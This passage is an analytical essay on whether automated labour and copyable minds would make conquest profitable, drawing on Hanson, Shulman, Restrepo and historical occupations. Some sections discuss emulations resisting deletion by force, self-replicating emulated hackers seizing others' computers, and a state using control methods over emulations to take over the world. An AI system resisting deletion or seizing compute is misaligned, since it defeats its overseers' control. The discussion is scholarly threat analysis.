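Restrepo's formula supports part of this. If people died, a conqueror with abundant compute would lose only a small share of total output. But that is not a reason to kill them, because each person still adds something to output. Restrepo also shows that if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages are at least as high as they were before AGI. A few workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as people did before. In a competitive economy, their move would not raise total output, so the work they left must have been worth at least as much as what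 they produce in the zone.

The proof fails if the workers in that zone need land or energy that the AGI economy could use instead. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett described how wages could fall a long way. If AGI workers multiply faster than other capital grows, each additional worker adds less, and everyone's wage drops unless technology makes up the difference. Barnett guessed that there was about a one in three chance of human wages falling below subsistence before 2045.

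The case for replacing a population depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If people earn more than they need to live on, a conqueror gains by taking their property and leaving them to work. If they earn less, they use up food, land and power worth more than their work, and a conqueror who cared only about wealth would be better off without them. Even then, the conqueror would have to consider that people who expect to be killed fight harder than people who expect to pay taxes to a new government, and that other countries would have to assume they might be next.

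Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a related argument about how states treat their own citizens. States and companies look after people, they write, partly because people bring in taxes and profits and partly because people affect who stays in power. Labour-replacing AI would weaken the first reason. It would also make leaders less dependent on people's cooperation, since a leader with an automated army needs fewer people to go along with an order. Drago and Laine call the result the intelligence curse, comparing it to a country that lives on oil revenue and neglects its schools because it doesn't need an educated workforce.

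The argument has consequences for deterrence, though war is not its subject. A government that got its revenue from data centres would lose little of it if an enemy killed its civilians, so a threat against its cities might restrain it less than a threat against its power stations. It would also have less financial reason to protect civilians with air defences and shelters.

Drago and Laine are less consistent about how much incentives explain. In one chapter they partly credit the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment for states' growing concern for their people. In the next they write that powerful actors do not care about anyone out of goodness, and they leave those ideas out of the explanation. The best case they describe is a richer and more unequal Norway, where oil pays for much of what the state does and people still live well. Norway's voters can remove a government that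 neglects them, and they would keep that power after losing their jobs, as long as elections still decided who governed. Drago and Laine do not think the curse is inevitable, and they propose stronger democratic institutions and wider access to AI to avoid it.

Hanson, writing three decades earlier about much the same economics, saw no clear military implications in emulations, apart from the dangers of a sudden transition. He pointed out that cheaper soldiers do not settle whether attack or defence is less expensive. He did not consider whether cheap labour would change what an invader could gain.

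### Trade, upkeep and new hardware

A country that wants resources or compute can buy them. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, writing about AIs and people, said that many social scientists, perhaps most, think war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade between rational, well-informed parties who can communicate and negotiate. Cheap labour doesn't change this, because fighting still destroys value that a deal would preserve.

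In the invented territory of machines, the attacker spends 40 on the war and expects to win 0.7 × 66, or about 46. It therefore pays about 87 cents for each dollar's worth of property it expects to capture, while a buyer would pay the full dollar. That saving is too small to cover much retaliation, or many cancelled contracts in other countries. But a seller of computing time can cut off a customer that becomes a rival, and a country that fears this may be tempted to seize the machines instead. This would be a commitment problem of the kind Goldstein expects between AIs and humans.

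Hanson suggested that a shared interest in secure property also restrains groups, which is why most of those that could plunder their neighbours do not try. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they know that the blond people might be killed next week, and some of their best friends are tall. He thought this restraint was weaker between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, so it is only a limited safeguard against war.

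Captured hardware also loses value if nobody maintains and replaces it. Chips fail, and the conqueror may no longer be able to buy spares from the companies that made them. Even if every chip keeps working, the conqueror's share of the world's compute shrinks as others add more. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A data centre with 3 percent of the total in January would have had 1 percent by December.

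Capturing a chip factory would avoid this problem only if the factory could run without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. An invader that captured a plant making only the processors would still need memory and packaging from elsewhere.

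Unlike land, hardware is a manufactured good, so people can make more of it. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* sets out two principles with opposite implications for the price of chips. If AGI can do whatever ambitious people can, it will keep finding profitable new uses for chips, which would keep their price high. But manufacturers usually respond to high demand by building more factories and learning to produce more cheaply, which would lower the price. The price at any moment depends on whether demand or supply is growing faster.

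Chips are hardly worth an invasion when supply outpaces demand, because they are cheap. When demand outpaces supply, they are valuable enough to tempt an invader, but their high price also rewards anyone who builds another factory, and a government could spend its war money on that instead.

### Growing instead of conquering

A country that wants more compute can seize it or wait to build it. Suppose its stock doubles every T months and it attacks a rival with an equal stock. As in the territory example, it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 40 percent of the rival's hardware. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of its original stock, which brings its expected total to 1.42 times the original. Peaceful growth would have produced the same increase in T × log₂(1.42) months, or about half a doubling time.

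Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which implies a doubling time of about 8.7 months. If a war halted the country's own growth for more than half that time, a little over four months, because its suppliers cut it off or the money went to the army, the country would end up with less compute than if it had stayed at peace. If the war only halved the rate of growth, it could last almost nine months before leaving the country worse off.

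The gain is larger if the rival has more to take, and in a slow-growing economy it would take far longer to get the same gain through growth. The odds of winning and the damage are the same throughout the table.

| Rival's stock, compared with the attacker's | Attacker's expected stock after the war | Peaceful growth that achieves the same, at an 8.7-month doubling time | The same, at a 16-year doubling time |
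|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.11 times the original | 1.3 months | 2.3 years |
| Equal | 1.42 times | 4.4 months | 8.1 years |
| Four times as large | 2.68 times | 12.4 months | 22.8 years |

The last column uses Hanson's doubling time for an economy without machine intelligence. At that growth rate, even a war of several years could leave the attacker better off if it did little damage at home. Faster growth makes waiting a much better alternative to war. If retaliation destroyed 30 percent of the attacker's own hardware, the expected gain from attacking an equal rival would be worth only six weeks of growth.

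The calculation also favours the attacker by assuming that captured chips help to produce more chips. At present, data centre owners mostly get more chips by buying them from a few manufacturers, so captured chips would be a one-time gain that mattered less each month as everyone's purchases grew.

This argument does not rule out a quick seizure. An attacker that took a rival's data centres in a week and had them running within a month would gain time, as long as its suppliers kept selling to it. The argument also does not apply to an attack on the source of growth. If one side captured the only factories that could make advanced chips, and could run them, it would speed up its own growth and slow everyone else's, which could be worth more than any stock of finished chips.

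Waiting also stops being an alternative when an essential input cannot grow. If a country has already used every available site for power and cooling, its stock of compute no longer doubles, and it can get another 42 percent only by buying or conquering. Builders have kept up so far. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single data centre had doubled every ten months. But at the recent rate, the world's compute would grow a thousandfold in about seven years, and energy or land might run short before then.

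The remaining exception is a lead that widens because the larger country grows faster. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with twice its rival's compute stays twice as large as long as both grow at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what would happen if growth rates kept rising after AGI, so that the leader pulled further ahead. As a deliberately extreme example, suppose that each country grows in proportion to the square of its size, and one starts out twice as large as the other. When the leader has grown tenfold, the follower has not yet doubled, and the leader is eleven times as large.

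Economists disagree about whether growth would accelerate like this. In Restrepo's model, it does so only if the supply of compute grows explosively. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, a slight fall in people's share of output was enough to speed up growth greatly. The economy doubled every 16 years when that share was 25 percent and every 13 months when it was 24.1 percent. At 24 percent, steady growth was no longer possible. The exact figures are hard to trust when the results are this sensitive, but the sensitivity is also a reason not to rule out acceleration.

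A lead could last even without such acceleration. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models the AI capabilities, economy-wide AI use and computing infrastructure of a leader and a follower. Efficiency gains that let the follower match the leader's AI don't necessarily close the gap in infrastructure. Stealing a copy of the leader's AI wouldn't necessarily close it either, because the follower would gain no data centres.

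Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. In a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter thought that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. The countries falling behind would have a motive for preventive attack, since they would become relatively weaker with each month they waited. Destroying the leader's hardware would be enough to slow it down, so they would not need to capture any working chips.

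## Emulation scenarios: minds that can be restored from a copy

The threat of retaliation deters a country from attacking a faster-growing rival only if retaliation would destroy something the attacker can't easily replace. Writers on emulation have considered the extreme case, in which everyone in the attacking country is software with a backup. They have no such country to observe, so they reason from stated assumptions using ordinary economics and psychology.

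Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a book-length study of such a scenario. He assumes that emulations can run at many speeds and will arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks wrong, because AI models already do a good deal of skilled office work. His arguments about backups and hardware don't depend on the order, but those about human temperament may not apply to AI models. A world of many competing AI systems is still "fairly underexplored", according to a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*.

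### A first strike by copies

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A first strike by either would destroy the other, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care mainly about themselves, each faces a 90 percent chance of death, which deters them. A superorganism would replace its dead on hardware built with the spoils of war, so the loss would be no worse than its routine deletion and copying of members.

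A population that has shrunk to a tenth of its size needs log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to grow back. The pace depends on how fast factories make hardware, as Hanson noted in Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). He has estimated that an emulation economy would double every month, and at that rate the population would recover in a little over three months. Hanson's colleague, the economist Bryan Caplan, called this estimate Hanson's "single craziest claim". Caplan expects zoning rules and shortages of natural resources to slow construction, and he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*. If they did double it, a 16-year doubling time would fall to 8 years, and the recovery would take 27 years.

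Under Fearon's condition for surprise attacks, quick recovery from retaliation could be dangerous. In Shulman's example, whoever strikes first is certain to win. A peaceful division is then stable only if the two sides' losses from retaliation add up to at least the value of the prize. If the sides are equal, each must consider retaliation a loss of at least half that value. People facing a 90 percent chance of death surely would, but a superorganism that expected to recover in three months might not. If both powers were superorganisms, each would want to strike first.

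The example omits some limits on what the attacker gains and how quickly it recovers. If the first strike completely destroys the other power, no hardware is left to capture, only land, minerals and places to generate energy. The attacker also needs factories to recover, and a retaliator could target those instead of the population. If the surviving tenth of the country had no chip plants, it would have to rebuild them before the first doubling could begin.

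Shulman also considers only two powers. A third that stayed out of the war would keep growing while the attacker recovered. After 3.3 doublings, the attacker would be back at its old size, and a bystander that had started at the same size would be ten times as large. If both then grew at the same rate, the attacker would never catch up. Even a superorganism that did not mind losing its members would have good reason to care about falling permanently behind a rival.

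### Why copies might accept deletion

Some people already hold views that would make deletion acceptable to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as memory, rather than strict identity. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that this question concerns a person's successor, whereas the copies in a superorganism are more like siblings. He adds that a soldier willing to die once for her country might die for it a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects.

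Competition could then make acceptance of deletion common among emulations. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy for a task of an hour or less, delete the copy, and start the next task with a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold. Owners could also test training methods on millions of copies and keep only the best graduates. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape these practices. But with wages close to running costs, groups that accepted deletion could outbid it for hardware, and countries that banned the practice might fall behind those that allowed it.

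An emulation's attitude to routine deletion is a poor guide to how it would feel about war. Hanson expects emulations to regard a deleted short-lived copy as a part of themselves they choose not to remember. That attitude is believable when only an hour of memory is lost and the original lives on, but retaliation could kill the original too. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, doubts that copies would accept even routine deletion, since each would be a full emulation with its own identity, and suggests that their resistance could be a large source of conflict.

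Superorganisms might also find it easier to keep the peace. Treaties on dangerous technology often fail because neither side will let the other's inspectors move freely through its territory. Shulman suggests inspections by joint teams of copies from both governments, running inside a program that both sides can check. The copies could send only short, public messages, and their hosts would regularly reset them to a saved state, so they couldn't carry military secrets home. This would ease a commitment problem that human inspectors can't solve, because people can't be made to forget what they have seen. It would work only if both sides trusted the computers the inspectors ran on.

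### What shared values cost

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain. Successful organisms and firms often enforce loyalty on a small scale, but larger groups such as nations achieve much less of it. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, so their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences takes effort. Constantly replacing workers with fresh copies of one approved mind prevents drift but throws away what each worker has learned. There may be no easy way to merge a thousand specialists back into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist in that task.

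Hanson also thought that property, contracts and trade could supply most of the gains that Shulman attributed to self-sacrifice. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land yielded too little, without having to love the farmers who replaced them. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for hardware. Hanson conceded that workers copied from one trained mind would find it a little easier to cooperate. He expected this to produce somewhat larger organisations, but nothing close to a civilisation with one set of values.

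This is a strong reply to the prediction that superorganisms will take over the economy, but a weaker one to the first-strike example. Courts and police enforce contracts within a country, but nobody can do the same between two nuclear powers. Hanson acknowledged that the gains from coordination can be huge in war. A small group of identical copies in control of the weapons would also be enough for the example to work, even if the rest of the population did not share their values and was terrified of retaliation.

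### Whether emulations would make war pay

Hanson and Shulman argued about war in 2008 blog posts, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Shulman expected war to become profitable for many states. Once foreigners' labour was worth less than the cost of keeping them alive, he wrote, the prospect of trading with them or taxing them would no longer protect them. He thought a leading state would more likely begin by disarming its rivals than by killing their people.

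Hanson answered that emulation would displace competitors by lowering costs, as most new technologies do, whereas nuclear weapons are useful only for war. He wrote that war was rare and becoming rarer, and that people who assume their rivals are fighting a total war will fight one themselves. James Miller, another contributor, replied that war is rare mostly because it isn't beneficial, so new incentives could bring it back. Hanson accepted that war can be beneficial, but wanted a specific reason to expect it in this scenario. Shulman's point about trade and taxes doesn't quite supply one. It explains why a conqueror might treat a defeated population badly, but a state that wants land or machines can still buy them.

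Shulman made a better case that war could break out within an emulation society. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work in a server farm. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of Bob, who knows the new language, can pay more for the hardware, so the owner is about to delete every copy of Alice. The copies might resist by force, and other emulations who expect the same fate might join them. Shulman concluded that owners could keep their property only if they had very effective ways to control emulations, and that a state could use the same methods to build an obedient army and take over the world.

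Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted starvation and the killing of the old without living under totalitarian governments. He also listed precautions, such as using trackers to disable hardware due for repossession and introducing new versions slowly so that obsolete ones don't all face deletion together. These might work in peacetime, when owners can choose the timing, but a strike that destroyed most of a country's hardware would threaten millions of emulations with eviction on the same day.

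### Poverty, age and crowded cities

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes several influences on how often emulations would fight. Their poverty suggests more war, but most of them are near a peak of productivity that comes after 50 or more years of experience, and he expects minds of that age to prefer peace to excitement. They live in a few big cities, which suggests fewer small wars but more big ones. They need not fear death, he writes, but they would fear war's destruction.

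Together, these influences could make war more or less common, but Hanson expected it to remain rare, as he wrote in *The Future of Slavery* on Overcoming Bias. The effect of age is uncertain because an old emulation has no ageing body. Old emulations should become more peaceful if people do so mainly because they have seen more of life, but they might not if the cause is physical decline.

Crowding creates a clearer danger. Fast emulations have to live close together to hold a conversation. For minds running a thousand times faster than a person, Hanson puts the limit for meetings at 15 kilometres. A signal takes about a tenth of a millisecond to cover that distance and come back, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. He imagines cities so dense that cooling pipes fill about half their volume, which would make the pipes an easy target. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded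 Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a few big bombs could wipe out the entire population. Distant backups would save the minds, but the working copies would lose much of their ability to work together if they spread out.

The speed at which emulations run may also affect the risk of war. Caplan (Econlib, 2016) argued that emulations with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first biological humans they met. Emulations would live through years in a single day, so even a small risk of conflict per generation would add up. At a thousand times human speed, about 33 generations of 30 years pass in one calendar year. A 1 percent risk of war per generation then becomes a 28 percent risk per calendar year.

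This calculation probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that the risk depends on how much time the emulations experience. Armies, factories, harvests and human elections still move at their usual pace. Fast thinking could even prevent some wars. If a warning reported a missile half an hour away, a mind running at that speed would experience three weeks in which to check whether the warning was false.

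### Stolen processor time

An attacker can take over computers without damaging them. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argued that the danger of emulation depends partly on how easily someone could break into other people's computers. They concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if those cycles are easy to steal.

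A stolen computer could run another skilled worker, including another thief. If 1,000 emulated hackers each took over enough hardware every week to run one more copy, and the copies did the same, there would be about a million of them after ten weeks. In the invented territory worth 100, an invasion wrecked 40 percent of the machines, but a digital seizure would wreck none. The owner could still cut the power, which would work as a crude remote lock if somebody noticed the theft and could reach the switch.

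Besides protecting business, secure computers would therefore force anyone who wanted a rival's hardware to take it physically, which brings damage and the risk of retaliation. Eckersley and Sandberg argued that openly publishing emulation methods should also make the technology safer if owners can protect the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured openness, and thought it safer for emulation to come early, while processors were slow and its effects would be gradual. Chips have become faster in the more than ten years since, so that reassurance is now weaker.

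### Stolen minds and forced labour

A thief might want to steal an emulated mind as well as the hardware it runs on. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets or lost investments. The emulation researcher Anders Sandberg raised a similar worry in Gizmodo, that people could illegally copy digital minds and sell the copies.

In *The Future of Slavery*, a review of the economics of slavery, Hanson found that most slaves in history were captured in war. A victor who didn't expect to hold the territory, and feared that the defeated would recover and take revenge, could kill them or carry them off. Captives were valuable only once they reached a place where they could work. A raider could send a captured emulation home as a file in minutes, and would need only one captive, because copies of a single productive mind could fill every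 slave job.

Hanson thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery, and from secretly running a stolen copy. A commenter on Overcoming Bias supposed, as an illustration, that wages exceeded running costs by 0.1 percent, and noted that monitoring the slave could easily use up that much. But in *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a less extreme outcome, with nearly all wages falling to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. At the top of that range, a worker who costs $1 to run earns $4, so someone who paid only the running costs would keep three-quarters of the wage. Slavery would become unprofitable only if wages fell much closer to running costs.

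Caplan thinks most emulations would effectively be slaves anyway. He argued on Econlib that most people would not regard emulations as human, and that laws would reflect this. Humans would choose whose brains to copy and under what conditions, and could choose docile people. Employers now treat workers well partly because they can't tell how much each is capable of. With emulations, an employer could find out by offering a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, then threaten every later copy with pain if it did worse. He saw little reason to fear a revolt by docile workers. Because Caplan doubts that emulations would be conscious, he considers this a great outcome for humanity.

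Hanson argues that force works best for simple tasks such as picking cotton or rowing a galley. In complex jobs, workers who resent their owners can do too much damage and have too little reason to think, so owners have often let skilled slaves keep part of their earnings. A poor emulation could also run more slowly and stay free. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either have to expect good treatment or die against their will. He adds that slaves were usually a minority, about 10 percent in both the Roman Empire and the American South. His figure for the South is far too low, since about a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved in 1860. Forced labour can therefore support a large part of an economy when the work suits it.

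Peter McCluskey, commenting on Econlib, raised the problem of supervising fast emulations. A human owner who checked on them once a day would see them only every three or four years of their time, about as often as a shipowner once saw sailors on the longest voyages. The owner could put other emulations in charge, but would then have to keep those overseers loyal. Another Econlib commenter (2016) had employed a man on work release from prison and found that he was more productive once he was free. This is only one case, but it fits Hanson's point about motivation.

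This dispute matters less than it seems to for a state deciding whether to attack, because stealing a copy would be enough in either case. If Hanson is right, a raider would earn little from slaves. If Caplan is right, the raider already has all the docile workers it can run, and would gain only by capturing someone with skills its own workers lack.

### What a restorable mind can still lose

Deterring a society of emulations would require threatening losses that a backup doesn't repair. Losing even recent memories can be serious. Hanson thinks an emulation could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of its own time, but a strike on its city would also destroy any archive stored there. If it sends a copy to a distant site once a day, it risks losing a day of memories when running at human speed, but 2.7 years at a thousand times that speed, including everything it learned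 and everyone it met in that time. A temporary copy made that morning for one task has far less to lose, so it would make a more fearless soldier.

The loss of every backup is permanent, but bombs alone are unlikely to cause it. If an enemy had a 90 percent chance of destroying each storage site, independently of the others, an emulation would need 44 sites to bring the risk of losing them all below 1 percent. At 50 percent, 7 would be enough. Storage is small and easy to hide. The greater danger is that all the sites fail together, because malicious code spreads to every one or somebody destroys the only key to the encrypted files.

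Every extra site also gives thieves another chance to steal a copy. If each site has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking its copy, the risk of at least one leak is 7 percent with 7 sites and 36 percent with 44. Encryption lowers this risk, but the key still needs protection. An emulation that fears the torture of a stolen copy more than death may keep fewer backups, which makes it easier to kill. A reputation for stealing copies would therefore make a state's bombs more frightening too, by discouraging backups.

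If an enemy captures a copy, no backup can restore the owner's exclusive control of it. The captor could question the same saved mind thousands of times, resetting it after each failure and keeping the approach that worked best. This is especially dangerous for a superorganism, even if its members don't mind dying, because all its soldiers and officials may be copies of a few people. An enemy that learned how to deceive or persuade one of them could use the method on the rest.

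Hardware is what a retaliator can most reliably destroy. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so a country that lost 90 percent of its machines could run its whole population on the rest at a tenth of the former speed. With good backups, even people who cared only about themselves would face slower lives until factories replaced the lost machines, rather than the 90 percent chance of death in Shulman's example.

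Running every emulation again after a war would require the owners of the surviving machines to share them. If the owners rented them to the highest bidder instead, emulations without savings would stay in storage until prices fell, which might never happen. A backup that nobody runs is little better than death to someone who wants to go on living, so these emulations would have as much reason as a human population to oppose a war. Their fear could deter their government only if they had some say in the decision to attack.

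## Historical evidence: what conquerors gained from skilled populations

No country has fought a war over minds stored as files, so history can show only how well skills protected a society when people held them. If past conquerors profited from skilled populations anyway, those skills were a weaker deterrent to begin with, and making minds copyable would remove less protection.

### Five occupied industrial societies

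*Does Conquest Pay?* (Liberman 1996) compared five occupations: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg from 1914 to 1918, France and Belgium in the German Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire from 1910 to 1945, Germany in Western Europe from 1940 to 1944, and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe from 1945 to 1989. Liberman concluded that ruthless occupiers could profit from industrial societies. Germany gained little from Belgium in the First World War, and the occupiers of the Ruhr gained little at first, which he attributed to a lack of ruthlessness. That explanation is hard to test on five cases, because anyone can say afterwards that a failed occupier should have been harsher.

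Liberman estimated that a resentful vassal was worth about half as much, economically, as a committed ally. For example, if a government puts 40 percent of its own output into a war and extracts 20 percent of a conquered country's, it gets half as much from the conquered economy as it would from a domestic economy of the same size. *Vassals can be good for you*, a 1996 review of Liberman's book in Times Higher Education, called the estimate surprisingly high.

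The review also quotes Liberman's finding that West Europeans each contributed far more to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Russians or Greeks did. Their economies were more productive, and most people seemed willing to collaborate indefinitely. In these cases the conqueror gained more from the more skilled populations, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skills made conquest less profitable.

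### How Germany made France pay

French payments to Germany show how an occupier could profit from skilled people without supervising their work. In *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) compared the payments with French gross domestic product, though the occupation covered only part of 1940 and 1944.

| Year | Payments to Germany, billions of francs | Share of French GDP |
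|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

After adjustment for inflation, France's payments to Germany totaled 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP, not counting what German forces looted. Germany's own reparations after the First World War, which many Germans considered ruinous, were 83 percent of one year's GDP, and Germany borrowed more abroad in those years than it repaid. Occhino and colleagues also cite an estimate that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equalled 40 percent of its domestic tax revenue. France supplied 42 percent of that occupation revenue, or about 17 marks for every 100 that Germans paid in tax.

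Germany extracted wealth from France mostly by financial means. In 1940 it demanded 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the troops cost. The Vichy government raised this in roughly equal parts from taxes, bonds and newly printed money, and the German authorities spent it on French goods. A French finance inspector later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us." The Germans also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by at least half.

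French machinists and engineers could therefore keep working for wages from French employers, under French officials. Germany didn't need to know which of them were slacking, because it took its share through the currency. Vichy's leaders cooperated because they thought a peaceful transfer was a lesser evil than a violent one. The occupation was still harsh. Germany took 92 percent of France's oil and cut off 40 percent of its coal, and adults were left with about 1,500 calories a day, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2008).

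An attack on the invented territory worth 100 was unprofitable because war destroyed 70 percent of the value of people's skills. It would have been profitable if war had destroyed less than about 55 percent. France fell in six weeks, and most of its workers stayed where they were, so their skills protected it much less than the example assumes.

The German occupation of France lasted only four years, though, and the French economy shrank throughout, which Liberman attributed to a shortage of raw materials rather than to resistance. Germany also wanted goods that French factories could already make. Germany's success is therefore good evidence that a conqueror can run an existing industry, but much weaker evidence that it can profit from a society that gets rich by inventing things.

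A conqueror of data centres would need less cooperation than this, mainly from technicians, and the French record suggests most of them would stay at work. But Germany got its factories largely intact because France surrendered quickly, and data centres might not survive a longer fight.

### Brooks's objections

Brooks doubted that Liberman's sample was representative. It includes a country only if an invader defeated that country thoroughly enough to start extracting wealth. This tends to exclude populations that fight hard, such as the British in the Second World War or the Vietnamese between 1946 and 1975, who would probably have been the hardest to exploit. Some of the weaknesses that let Germany defeat France in 1940 may also have made France easy to occupy.

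The Soviet empire is Liberman's only case from after 1945, and Brooks considered it his weakest. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war but little from its other new satellites. The RAND Corporation estimated that by 1980 the empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet national product, with almost two-thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the subsidy to the East European allies at $17 billion a year. Liberman had anticipated the objection about subsidies, arguing that the allies spent more than they received on armies that served Soviet purposes. Brooks questioned whether an army counts as an economic gain, and whether Polish or Czechoslovak troops would have fought for Moscow at all.

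Brooks also argued that the most advanced economies had changed since Liberman's main cases. An occupier has to supervise people to stop them from shirking or supplying the resistance, and close supervision tends to reduce innovation. This matters little on an assembly line but much more in a research laboratory, where a supervisor can't easily tell an idle worker from one who is thinking about a hard problem.

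Software would weaken this argument. An owner can give the same task to two copies of a program and compare the results, or restore a saved version that worked well, neither of which is possible with an uncooperative engineer. Supervision would still be hard where nobody can check the quality of the work.

Production also spread across borders. A conqueror who captured a car industry used to get nearly everything needed to make a car, but now it might get only a transmission factory. It would have to build the rest, convert other plants or buy the missing parts. It could sell transmissions instead, but foreign buyers would look for other suppliers because the factory might be bombed, sanctioned or starved of investment. A captured chip factory would likewise be only one part of a production chain, while a working data centre is closer to a finished product that the conqueror could use.

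Firms had also begun to develop technology jointly. In 1992, for example, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to share the cost of developing a new chip. An attacker might therefore capture only part of a technology, or bomb a partner its own companies depended on.

Brooks added that companies can often buy what an army would otherwise have to take. By 1989, American firms owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and he saw no reason for the United States to invade Canada.

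Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 was an early test of what an invader can seize when wealth is stored as data. Saddam Hussein's forces searched the computers in Kuwait City's banks, but the money had already been transferred out electronically. Model weights could be sent out in the same way, but chips, like Kuwait's oil wells, could not.

Brooks acknowledged that his arguments had no strong historical test, because nobody had conquered any of the most advanced economies since they changed in the ways he described.

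### Why productive states leave oil alone

Some valuable targets hardly depend on skilled people. An oil reserve keeps its value even if the population flees, so the human-capital argument doesn't explain why a strong army would leave it alone. Coe and Markowitz (2021) raised this objection in *Crude Calculations*, arguing that existing theories can't explain why powerful countries no longer conquer states with easily extractable wealth. Their own explanation starts from the attacker's economy.

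In their account, higher productivity has two opposite effects on the profit from conquest. A productive country gives up more output for each worker or machine it sends to war, but it needs fewer of them to win. Let V be the value of the prize, A the military effort needed to take it, y what one unit of resources produces at home, and m the military effort that one unit supplies. The conquest uses A/m units, which would have produced yA/m at home, so the profit is V − yA/m.

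Suppose an oil field is worth 100 and taking it requires an effort of 60. A poor country, where each unit produces 1 at home (y = 1) or supplies 1 of effort in war (m = 1), uses 60 units and has a net gain of 40. A rich country with y = 10 and m = 4 needs 15 units, but they would have produced 150 at home, so it has a net loss of 50. If the rich country had improved its weapons as much as its factories, m would be 10. It would then need 6 units, which would have produced 60 at home, and its net gain would be 40, the same as the poor country's.

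The profitability of conquest therefore depends on the kind of innovation a country pays for. Coe and Markowitz document that since at least 1950 most investment in innovation has gone to civilian purposes, which should make conquest less profitable as countries grow richer. They then use the costs of comparable wars to put bounds on what two very different countries, the United States and Iraq, could earn by conquering the oil and gas of the Persian Gulf. They find both effects, but the lost production is larger, and large enough to make conquest generally unprofitable for today's most productive states.

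This is an estimate of profits, and it doesn't prove that governments decide on that basis. The United States and Iraq differ in much more than productivity, including their form of government and their access to foreign oil. The argument does fit the fact that Iraq, not the United States, invaded Kuwait. It also implies that skilled people have protected rich countries by having more profitable work to do than invading their neighbours.

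AI could undermine this protection in two ways. First, civilian innovation would no longer favour civilian work so strongly. A better tractor doesn't improve tanks, but a general-purpose model that plans deliveries might also plan an army's supplies. If AI multiplied y and m by the same amount, the cost of conquest would stop rising with productivity.

The second is that the prize could be worth more to a more productive conqueror. A barrel of oil sells for the same price whoever pumps it, but a captured computer is worth more to an owner with better software. Suppose the prize is 100 undamaged machines, each of which produces y once it runs the conqueror's software. The poor country still gains 40, but the rich country now gives up the output of 15 machines and gets 100 machines, a gain of 850. The more productive country has the stronger motive, the opposite of the result for oil.

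That gain assumes that the machines survive and still work, and that their owner could not simply license the better software.

### Do educated countries fight less?

Statistical studies can include the many countries that nobody attacked. In *The Human Capital Peace*, Francis (2009) tracked politically relevant dyads over time. These are pairs of states that could plausibly fight, usually because they are neighbours or one is a major power. Francis found robust evidence that human capital may significantly lower the likelihood of militarised conflict between states.

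Francis gave four reasons why this might happen, and copying would affect each differently. One is that educated people give up more by serving in an army, and their deaths and injuries cost the economy more. Being able to restore minds from copies would reduce this cost.

Another explanation is that a conqueror can't easily seize or transfer human capital. This is the ruined-prize argument, and it would fail for any skill that a thief could copy. Education may also change what a society thinks of war. That effect could outlast the economic value of skills if people kept learning for other reasons.

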